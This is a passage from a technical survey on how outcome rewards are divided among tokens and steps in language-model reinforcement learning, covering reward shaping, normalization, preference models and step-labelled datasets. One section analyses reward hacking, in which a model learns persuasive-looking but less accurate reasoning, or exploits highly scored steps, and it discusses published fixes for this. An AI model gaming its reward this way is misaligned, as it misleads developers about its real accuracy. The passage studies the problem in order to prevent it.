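Writing a reward as a difference in potentials does not guarantee that the best policies stay the same if the potential depends on later text. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims that its reward leaves the best policies unchanged. But its potential is a model's score for the reasoning so far if the final answer is correct, and zero otherwise. The prefix B can lead to a correct or an incorrect answer, so it has no single potential.

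The reward in that paper also changes the totals. A wrong answer gets 0, and a correct one gets between 1 − α and 1, depending on how well the reasoning scores. With α at 0.5, a model that is right 60 percent of the time with top-scoring reasoning averages 0.6, while one that is right 80 percent of the time with the lowest-scoring reasoning averages 0.4. The reward may be useful if developers want well-organized reasoning, but it can give a less accurate model a higher average.

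### Discounting, cut-offs, clipping and normalization

Discounting breaks the equivalence because the credits of a response no longer count equally. With a discount factor of 0.9, B's average weight in the small tree is 0.45 under terminal credit and 0.55 under early credit. Discounting the next potential by the same factor removes the difference, but then the undiscounted credits no longer add up to the score. He et al. point out a related mistake, which is to discount the token rewards but use an update formula derived without discounting. Token t's weight is then multiplied by 1/γ^(t−1), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the 500th token has about 150 times the weight of the first, although discounting was meant to emphasize earlier tokens.

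Shaping needs a potential of zero wherever a response stops, including at a cut-off. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) deliberately breaks this rule. It measures how far an attempt has progressed along a reference solution, rewards each segment for the progress it adds, and lets failed attempts keep that reward. This gives the model something to learn from when it never succeeds. It could also favor a cautious strategy over a risky one. Always getting halfway earns 0.5, while succeeding 30 percent of the time and otherwise making no progress earns 0.3 on average.

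Bonuses outside the shaping form can change the best policy too. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards that a language model writes for another learner, warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favor longer attempts or a delayed ending. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate this way, but it can still change which attempts earn the most reward.

Papers disagree about whether the guarantee holds when the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that it does. *Length Value Model* (2026) states that it no longer applies directly, and recommends freezing the potential before training the policy. In language model training, an algorithm can score each whole response with a single version of the potential. The middle terms then cancel, so changing the potential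 between updates does not bias the average. But it does change the values a critic must predict, which could make training less stable.

PPO and GRPO also clip updates. They often take several steps on the same batch and stop changing a token's probability once it has risen or fallen by a set fraction, such as 20 percent. Suppose the model picks D after B 10 percent of the time, and the algorithm subtracts nothing from the weights. Terminal credit raises D until the limit stops it at 12 percent. Early credit lowers C from 90 percent until the limit stops it at 72 percent, when D has reached 28 percent. The average update is the same at the first step, but early credit can change the model much more over a single batch.

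Normalization is harmless if it only divides every weight by the same number, which acts like changing the learning rate. He and colleagues describe it that way, but their description does not fit methods that normalize credits within each response. Subtracting a response's mean credit removes the outcome score, because the centered credits add up to zero. In BD, terminal credit becomes −1/2 and 1/2, so B's weight is 0, the same as in BC. Singh and colleagues center their Monte Carlo credits this way in one experiment but add them to the ordinary GRPO weight, which keeps the outcome score in the update.

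*TACO* (2026) presents a method for training models to use tools. The model answers before and after a tool call, and the call is credited with the change in correctness. This credit is a difference in potentials, but the method then applies GRPO's normalization to it. The paper therefore presents the shaping theorem as support for the form of its reward, not as a guarantee for the whole training procedure.

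### The same average at different speeds

Two credits with the same average update can differ greatly in noise. Suppose the model picks D after B only 1 percent of the time. With terminal credit, this choice gets no update until the model picks D, which takes 100 visits on average, and then it gets a large push toward D. With early credit, the model gets a tiny push away from C on nearly every visit. The variance of the push is almost 10,000 times higher with terminal credit. If the model already picked D 99 percent of the time, the variance would be higher with early credit by the same factor.

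Subtracting the prefix value is the usual way to reduce noise. He and colleagues derive it as near-optimal under the simplifying assumption that a token's score is unrelated to the size of its gradient. That assumption fails in this example because the rare token D has both the high score and the large gradient, and subtracting the prefix value of 0.01 removes only about 2 percent of the variance. Early credit does so much better partly because C and D are the only options. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, pushing the model away from one wrong token gives it little guidance toward the right one.

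On a single batch, finer credit can change the update greatly. Singh and colleagues measured the part of each update that no reweighting of whole responses could produce. It made up 86 to 95 percent of the update's size, both for their Monte-Carlo credits and for the same credits shuffled within each response. Only the unshuffled credits pointed in a useful direction, so a large change to the update is not evidence that the credits are good. The team's comparisons at equal compute showed that even credits that improve each update may not be worth the compute they take.

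He and his colleagues also expect finer estimates to help in practice, despite their paper's title. They propose TRePO, which samples continuations from selected points, much as VinePPO does, to make the update less noisy.

### Ranking unfinished responses

Developers also use credits to guide a search. They add up each unfinished response's credits so far and keep the responses with the highest sums. How the outcome judgment is divided among the steps matters here even with unlimited data, because the sums under two different credits differ by the potential.

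| Credit | Sum at A | Sum at B | Which prefix the search keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Early | 0 | 1 | B |
| DPO | −0.357 | 0.263 | B |
| Arbitrary | 5 | −2 | A |

A search that keeps only A can never find BD, although all four credits fit the judgments equally well. The same problem arises when an algorithm abandons an unpromising response early to save compute. Sums of DPO's log-ratios or of changes in prefix value are reasonable guides because both estimate something about the eventual result, but terminal credit gives no guidance until the response ends. Rafailov and colleagues' beam search avoids the problem because it uses only the policy's probabilities.

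All these credits give complete responses the same ranking by total, but not by weakest step, the step with the lowest credit. Under terminal credit, the lowest credit is 0 in both BD and BC, so ranking by weakest step does not separate the success from the failure. Under early credit, the lowest is 0 in BD and −1 in BC. Yuan and colleagues used the weakest step to choose among solutions, so their results depended on how credit was divided among the steps as well as on the totals.

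*Stop Summation* introduces PURE, a training method that defines a prefix's value as the lowest reward still to come instead of the sum. The paper argues that sums lead a model to exploit steps with high rewards, while a minimum limits how much it can gain from any one step. But potentials do not cancel in a minimum, so two credits with the same total can have different best policies. PURE needs step rewards that are meaningful in themselves.

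### Experiments that change only the division

To test whether the division of credit matters, a study has to keep the total score fixed and compare ways of splitting it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) include such a comparison in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to converse with a simulated user on three tasks: tutoring a student who reveals a math problem bit by bit, writing a document to match an unstated goal, and diagnosing a patient.

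Their method, Norm-ITPO, trains a log-ratio model on the outcomes, as PRIME does, and adds up the model's token rewards within each turn. It converts these sums into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives each turn its share of the outcome score. As a baseline, the team drew the shares at random. The table gives the final scores, which include a length penalty, under GRPO and RLOO. RLOO is similar to GRPO but compares each attempt with the average of the others.

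| How the score is divided | RLOO: tutoring | RLOO: writing | RLOO: diagnosis | GRPO: tutoring | GRPO: writing | GRPO: diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 21.82 | 35.34 | 61.22 | 21.41 | 37.28 | 61.67 |
| At random | 24.01 | 33.45 | 60.82 | 20.71 | 36.00 | 58.64 |
| By a language model judge | 22.59 | 37.20 | 62.03 | 22.57 | 37.15 | 60.56 |
| By Norm-ITPO | 29.33 | 39.59 | 66.14 | 26.83 | 37.86 | 68.66 |

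Norm-ITPO beat the random split in all six comparisons, by 1.9 to 10.0 points, so how credit was divided affected training here. Part of the gain came from shorter responses. In tutoring with RLOO, accuracy rose 2.5 points, from 30.0 to 32.5 percent, which is less than half of the 5.3-point gain in score.

These results do not conflict with the invariance theorems, because the method does not meet the theorems' conditions. Under RLOO and GRPO, Wang and colleagues compare a turn's credit with the credit of the same turn in other attempts and leave out the credit of later turns. Each turn's share also depends on the whole conversation, including what came after that turn.

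The random split did about as well as no division, scoring between 3.0 points lower and 2.2 points higher. This is roughly what one would expect, because each turn's random share in a conversation with K turns averages 1/K, whatever the turn contains. On average, then, the split only makes the update smaller.

The team also trained with PPO, which does count later turns. Norm-ITPO scored 3.4 to 4.7 points higher than PPO with the undivided outcome score. The credits still depended on later turns, and the critic was inexact, so this comparison cannot show which of these two factors caused the difference.

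A null result can also be hard to interpret. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) examines token weights under LoRA, a popular method that saves memory by freezing the original model and training small added matrices. Many methods weight tokens by how uncertain the model is or how far it has moved from the reference policy. LoRA keeps the model close to the reference, so after normalization these weights can become nearly equal or concentrate on a few arbitrary tokens. An experiment might then find no benefit from uneven weights because the weights were nearly equal, or because they had little to do with what the model was learning.

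Lafuente-Mercado instead weights each token by how much the added matrices change the model's internal representation at that token. In a few runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their token weights, this weighting avoided both extremes and performed about as well as the alternatives.

### What a wrong division could teach

Giving too much credit to persuasive steps could teach a model to write more of them, even if they lower its accuracy. Suppose that at some point in a solution, a plain calculation leads to a correct answer 80 percent of the time and a persuasive argument does so 60 percent of the time. A judge reads the finished solutions and divides the score of each correct one. It gives the text from that point on half the score if the model wrote the calculation and nine-tenths if it wrote the argument. The average credit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for the calculation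 and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for the argument, so the model learns to prefer the argument. This happens even though the judge never rewards a wrong answer and each solution's credits add up to its score.

This is a calculation, not an observed result. In the closest observed cases, the rewards also changed each response's total. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a model trained on a process reward model's scores instead of the outcome score. One of its responses had a neat step-by-step format and a high process score, but a basic reasoning error led to the wrong answer. *Stop Summation* reports that models exploited highly rewarded steps when training summed the process rewards. In both cases, a wrong answer could earn a high total, which does not happen when a method only divides the outcome score.

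Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, looked for the same incentive in existing data, without training a model. They used about 84,000 responses to 5,750 questions, with each line of reasoning labeled 1 if good and −1 if poor. They added the labels to each response's outcome score and checked which response to each question had the highest total. Correct responses with the highest total for their question made up 7.4 percent of all responses, and wrong ones made up 3.2 percent. A long response with many plausible lines could outscore a short correct one.

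Forbes and colleagues propose two corrections, and no wrong response ranked highest with either one. The first lowers the process rewards of failed responses and raises those of successful ones, as much as needed to keep the successful ones ahead. The second subtracts the response's average process reward from each step's process reward, so the process rewards add up to zero and the total equals the outcome score.

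Subtracting the average preserves the ranking of complete responses, but it makes each step's reward depend on later steps. Suppose a model is choosing the last of three steps. The right step has a label of −1 and leads to a score of 1, while a plausible wrong step has a label of 1 and leads to a score of 0. Subtracting the average leaves two-thirds of the last label. Without the terms both options share, the last step's reward is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 for the right step and 2/3 for the wrong one. An algorithm that counts only the credit from each step onward would push the model toward the wrong step, even though the right one leads to a higher total reward.

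## What further information would single out one credit?

The four scores of the small tree are consistent with any credit for B, so determining it requires another kind of data or an added assumption. Developers could ask people to compare unfinished pieces of text or label individual steps, or they could use several checkers that each test one thing.

### Comparing fragments

A fragment is any run of consecutive steps in a response. Skalse and colleagues consider people who choose between fragments according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the sum of the rewards in each fragment. They show in Theorem 3.8 that, with unlimited data, these choices determine the reward of every possible step exactly, whereas comparisons of complete responses leave the potential undetermined.

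Comparisons determine this much under the theorem because they can include very short fragments, even single steps and the empty fragment, whose total credit is zero. If 73 percent of people prefer B to the empty fragment, B's credit is 1. The four credits below fit the same preferences between complete responses but predict different preferences between B and the empty fragment.

| Credit | A | B | Prefer B to A | Prefer B to nothing |
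|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Early | 0 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Arbitrary | 5 | −2 | 0.1% | 12% |
| DPO | −0.357 | 0.263 | 65% | 57% |

Asking 400 people to choose between A and B would easily distinguish terminal credit from early credit, since the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. To distinguish terminal credit from a credit that gives 1 to both A and B and subtracts it at the next step, people would also have to compare B with nothing. If the scores are known, every unfinished prefix needs at least one extra comparison, so a single 500-token solution needs at least 499.

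Like the result for complete responses, the theorem depends on the form of the noise in people's choices. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when fragments have a minimum length. If people can judge only whole sentences, their choices can determine the credit of each sentence but do not constrain how that credit is divided among its tokens.

### Summed reward or regret

People probably also don't judge an unfinished fragment by adding up the rewards inside it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall but has not hit it yet. In the second, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, because only the scrape has brought a penalty so far, but most people would probably prefer the second.

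The regret model accounts for this by including what can still happen. Let V* be the best total obtainable from a given point onward. For text, where the next state is certain,

regret of a fragment = V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the fragment + V*(end)]

If the reward is terminal credit, V* in the small tree is 1 at the prompt, 0 after A and 1 after B. A therefore has a regret of 1 and B has a regret of 0. After B, C has a regret of 1 and D has a regret of 0. Early credit gives the same regrets, because shaping changes the rewards and V* by amounts that cancel. If someone compares fragments by regret, then, no number of comparisons can distinguish the two credits.

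Suppose 73 percent of people prefer B to A. If they judge by summed reward, B earned 1 more than A, so D gets no credit if A's credit is zero. If they judge by regret, A gave up a chance of success that B kept, and the choice implies nothing about how to divide the score of BD. Comparing B with nothing could help show which model is right. Regret is never negative, so someone who judges by regret should not prefer any step to nothing more than half the time.

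Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, report that the regret model fits a set of human preferences better and learns from fewer of them. They also consider an algorithm that assumes people judge by summed rewards when they actually judge by regret. The algorithm learns the optimal advantage, which is the regret with its sign reversed, and treats it as a reward. If it learns without error, this is mostly harmless, because the optimal advantage is the true reward shaped by V*, so the best policies stay the same and learning is often faster.

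When a learned advantage contains errors, mistaking it for a reward can make a learner seek or avoid the end of a task. Treating the advantage as a reward changed performance in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs on small grid worlds. In 73 of those 75, the direction of the change depended, as predicted, on whether the learner could collect positive reward by going around in a loop. Text has no such loops, but a constant error per token would still favor longer or shorter responses.

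The two models agree about complete answers to one prompt, but they can differ about replies in the middle of a conversation, because the equivalence described in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) covers only fragments that run to the end of the task. For example, people may prefer a reply that asks a clarifying question because it will lead to a better answer later. If that reply's score is a reward, it should be added to the scores of later replies, whereas an advantage already includes the expected benefit, so the language model should choose the reply with the highest score. Knox and colleagues argue that interpreting the score as an advantage fits how developers train chatbots better, since the training treats each reply as a separate decision.

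### Three questions about a step

Developers ask people to label steps more often than to compare them. A developer might ask a labeler whether a step is correct, whether it helped, or whether another step would have been better, and the answers can conflict.

| Next step | Correct? | Chance of success afterward | Change | Shortfall from the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A useful substitution | Yes | 90% | +40 points | 0 |
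| Restating the question | Yes | 50% | 0 | 40 points |
| A slip the model usually catches | No | 45% | −5 points | 45 points |
| A valid method that is too long to finish | Yes | 15% | −35 points | 75 points |

The slip is the only incorrect step, but the valid method does much more damage. The substitution gets 40 points of credit if credit measures how much a step helped, and zero if it measures how far the step fell short of the best option. Unlike a step's correctness, both figures depend on who finishes the solution.

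Large datasets mix the question of whether a step is true with the question of whether it helps reach the right answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the first major mistake in a solution. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer, so a true statement could count.

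For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels for steps in solutions to competition problems. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also had to make progress. Everything else was negative, including correct calculations that were hard to check. In an example that OpenAI published with the data, a solution begins by restating the task of finding the largest number that divides both 20! and 200,000. The labeler rated this step 0 (neutral) because it was not wrong but made no progress, and rated the third step −1 (negative) because it factored 200,000 incorrectly. For about 5 percent of the data, labelers also rated several alternatives at each step, which comes closer to testing whether another step would have been better.

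Datasets also differ in how they treat the steps after a mistake. *ProcessBench* (2024) asks only for the earliest error. If step 2 of a solution contains the first error and step 3 draws a valid conclusion from it, the correct answer is step 2, regardless of how step 3 is judged. *BioPRM* (2026) covers biological protocols, and *AudioProcessBench* (2026) covers reasoning about sound recordings.

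| Dataset | Treatment of step 3 |
|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Incorrect, because not all the steps so far are correct |
| Lightman and colleagues | No label, because labeling stops at the first negative step |
| *ProcessBench* | No label, because only the earliest error counts |
| *BioPRM* | Not automatically incorrect |
| *AudioProcessBench* | Incorrect if it uses the error to advance the argument, with the original error recorded as the cause where possible |

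Correctness labels do not single out one credit under any of these conventions. If a labeler marks B and D as correct and C as incorrect, terminal credit still fits, with 1 for D and 0 for C, and so does early credit, with 0 for D and −1 for C. A developer could get a unique answer by asking for the chance of success at each prefix, because those chances would serve as the potential. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) separates the two kinds of label, using a language model to judge whether each step is correct and sampled continuations to estimate the chance of a correct answer.

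Treating one kind of label as the other has measurable drawbacks. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labeled the same 860,000 solutions both by sampling continuations and by asking a language model to check each step. They also trained a model on 264,000 of Lightman and colleagues' human-labeled examples.

| Source of the labels | Finding errors (F1 on ProcessBench) | Choosing the best of eight solutions (accuracy) |
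|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model judge | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The rankings are opposite, although the differences in the last column are small and a majority vote scored 66.2 percent, higher than all three. A method can do well at choosing among solutions by finding right answers, even when the reasoning behind them is flawed. The judge and the continuations agreed on where the error was in only about 40 percent of the data. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) traces such errors in the labels to the model writing the continuations, which may fix a wrong step or fail to finish from a correct one.

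### Do step labels add to outcome labels?

Early experiments suggested that step labels improve reasoning more than answers. Uesato and colleagues found that models trained on final answers got nearly as many grade-school problems right as models trained to imitate worked solutions, but more of their correct answers contained faulty reasoning. With reinforcement learning on final answers alone, the lowest rate of such errors was 12.4 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for the best method based on step feedback. Training against a reward model that had learned only from outcomes reduced the rate to 5.5 percent. The reward model's predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on.

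On harder problems, Lightman and colleagues found that step labels also helped in choosing correct answers. On recent science and mathematics exams, a reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for one trained on outcomes. The two models had learned from different solutions, so the team ran a smaller experiment with identical solutions, using the large step-trained model as the labeler. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data tested. Because the labels stopped at the first mistake, the only information they added about a wrong solution was the location of that mistake. The experiments used the reward models only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

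Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcome data are not inherently much worse. They fit a reward for each step so that the sums match the known totals, then pass the fitted rewards to an ordinary learning algorithm. With N responses of H steps each, the error in any policy's estimated average score is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidate reward functions) / N)

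up to smaller factors. C measures coverage, the largest ratio between how often the policy takes a step from some state and how often the data do. Knowing the true reward of every step would improve the bound only by factors that grow polynomially with H.

The guarantee covers the average scores of policies, which are the same for every credit that fits the totals, so the fitted reward for a step may not be the true one. The proof shows that the errors in the fitted rewards must nearly cancel by the end of a response. Along the way, the running total of these errors depends almost entirely on the current state, as a potential does.

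Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that C can be far larger for text than for a robot that keeps returning to the same states. A prefix contains everything written so far, so the ratio has to cover whole responses. If the older model gave each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9 and the trained model is nearly certain of each one, the ratio for that response is about 38,000. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that outcome labels are enough for long reasoning.

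More recently, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, had a model reason about a solution, label each step, and then predict whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended only on the prediction. With 3,200 solutions, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the older model trained on human labels. On a similar benchmark for agents, it improved only from 43.7 to 49.1 percent.

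This is consistent with the proof that outcomes do not determine a unique credit for each step. The model would have earned the same reward if it had swapped the meanings of its labels, writing 1 for wrong steps and 0 for right ones. The labels have their intended meaning because the prompt explains it and the model already knows a lot of mathematics.

Fan and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, the model's written reasoning must contain information about which steps are correct. One condition is that the steps' correctness nearly determines the outcome. But reasoning that contained only the right verdict would satisfy their bound on that information, since "this solution is wrong" implies that some step is wrong. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the model got better at locating the error. The evidence that it did comes from the benchmark results.

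Step labels still help other methods. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found them particularly important for locating errors, and its best overall result on ProcessBench came from a model with additional large-scale step supervision. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that they often reveal mistakes that the final answer hides. A model that can already check mathematics may need few step labels. Whether it needs many or few, the result is a better judgment of correctness, which still has to be converted into credit.

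### Separate checkers

Developers can also replace one overall score with several narrower ones. When a model writes a database query, one program can check the format, another whether the query runs, and a third whether it returns the right result. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRTPO, which divides each of these rewards among the tokens separately. The model recomputes the probability of each token in its response with and without the information used by one checker, such as an error message or a reference query. The tokens whose probabilities change most get the largest weights for that checker's reward. The weights average 1 over the response, so they change only how the credit is distributed.

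In one MRTPO example, the query is well formed and runs, but uses ">=" instead of ">". MRTPO places the credit for format on the tags around the answer, the credit for running on the query, and most of the penalty for the wrong result on ">= 30". Compared with spreading each reward evenly, MRTPO raised average accuracy over six test sets from 67.3 to 68.6 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6 to 73.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one.

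Separate scores narrow the question. A format checker that reads only the tags gives no reason to credit the rest of the query, assuming that a token gets no credit from a checker that doesn't read it. But each checker's score can still fit many ways of dividing credit among the tokens it does read. If a query returns the right result only when both the table and the column are right, the score doesn't determine how to split the credit between them, just as with B and D. MRTPO would split it according to how much each token's probabilities changed, but that rule is also a convention.

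### Blaming a token

Suppose an auditor wants to know why the response BC failed and looks for the token with the lowest credit.

| Credit | B | C | Token with the lowest credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Early | 1 | −1 | C |
| Arbitrary | −2 | 2 | B |
| DPO | 0.263 | −0.620 | C |

The auditor's conclusion depends on the normalization, even though the auditor may never have chosen one. A statement about what would have happened does not depend on it. The checker's scores establish that replacing C with D would have turned the failure into a success and that replacing B with A would not, and every credit in the table is consistent with both facts. Considering a specific replacement follows the economists' advice to choose a counterfactual of interest. In the database example, an auditor can change ">=" to ">" and run the query again.

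Some failures can't be blamed on a single token. The response AC fails, and it still fails if we replace only A, giving BC, or only C, giving AD. Only changing both tokens helps, yet DPO assigns all the blame to A. This reasonably describes when the response failed, but an auditor who called A the cause would omit that C would also have ruined a response beginning with B.

### Reporting a range

An auditor who still wants a number for B can report every value that fits the data under stated assumptions. Econometricians call this partial identification, an approach associated with Charles Manski. Skalse and colleagues follow Manski in describing all the rewards that fit under given assumptions, instead of adding assumptions until only one fits.

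For BD, the range depends on what the auditor is willing to assume:

| Assumption | Range for B's credit |
|---|---|
| The credits fit the four scores | Any number |
| B and D are correct, and correct steps never get negative credit | 0 to 1 |
| Credit is the change in prefix value, for a model that opens with B 25 to 75 percent of the time and picks D after B 50 to 90 percent of the time | 0.125 to 0.675 |
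| The same, but the model opens with B exactly half the time | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| The same, and it also picks D after B exactly half the time | 0.25 |

The second row comes from the requirement that the credits of B and D add up to 1. The last three rows use the earlier formula v(1 − p), where p is the chance of opening with B and v is the chance of picking D after B. More outcome judgments would not narrow any of these ranges. By contrast, if 60 percent of 400 people preferred B to nothing, and they judged by summed reward, B's credit would be about 0.41, with a 95 percent interval from 0.21 to 0.61. That interval would shrink as more people answered.

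The ranges can be too wide to use. If a correct solution has 500 correct steps, and the only assumption is that none of them gets negative credit, every step has a range from 0 to 1 and the auditor cannot rank them. Narrower ranges require stronger assumptions or more work, since each additional continuation policy needs a new set of continuations from every prefix. A training algorithm also needs a single number for each token rather than a range. Developers can reasonably pick any convenient credit for training if it leads to the same model, so ranges are mainly useful to people who want to draw conclusions from the credits.

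Even a fairly wide range can support some conclusions. B's credit is positive throughout the last three rows, so an auditor can report that B raised the chance of success for every model considered. But the auditor can't tell whether B contributed more than D when the model opens with B half the time, because D's credit then ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 and either token could have the larger credit.
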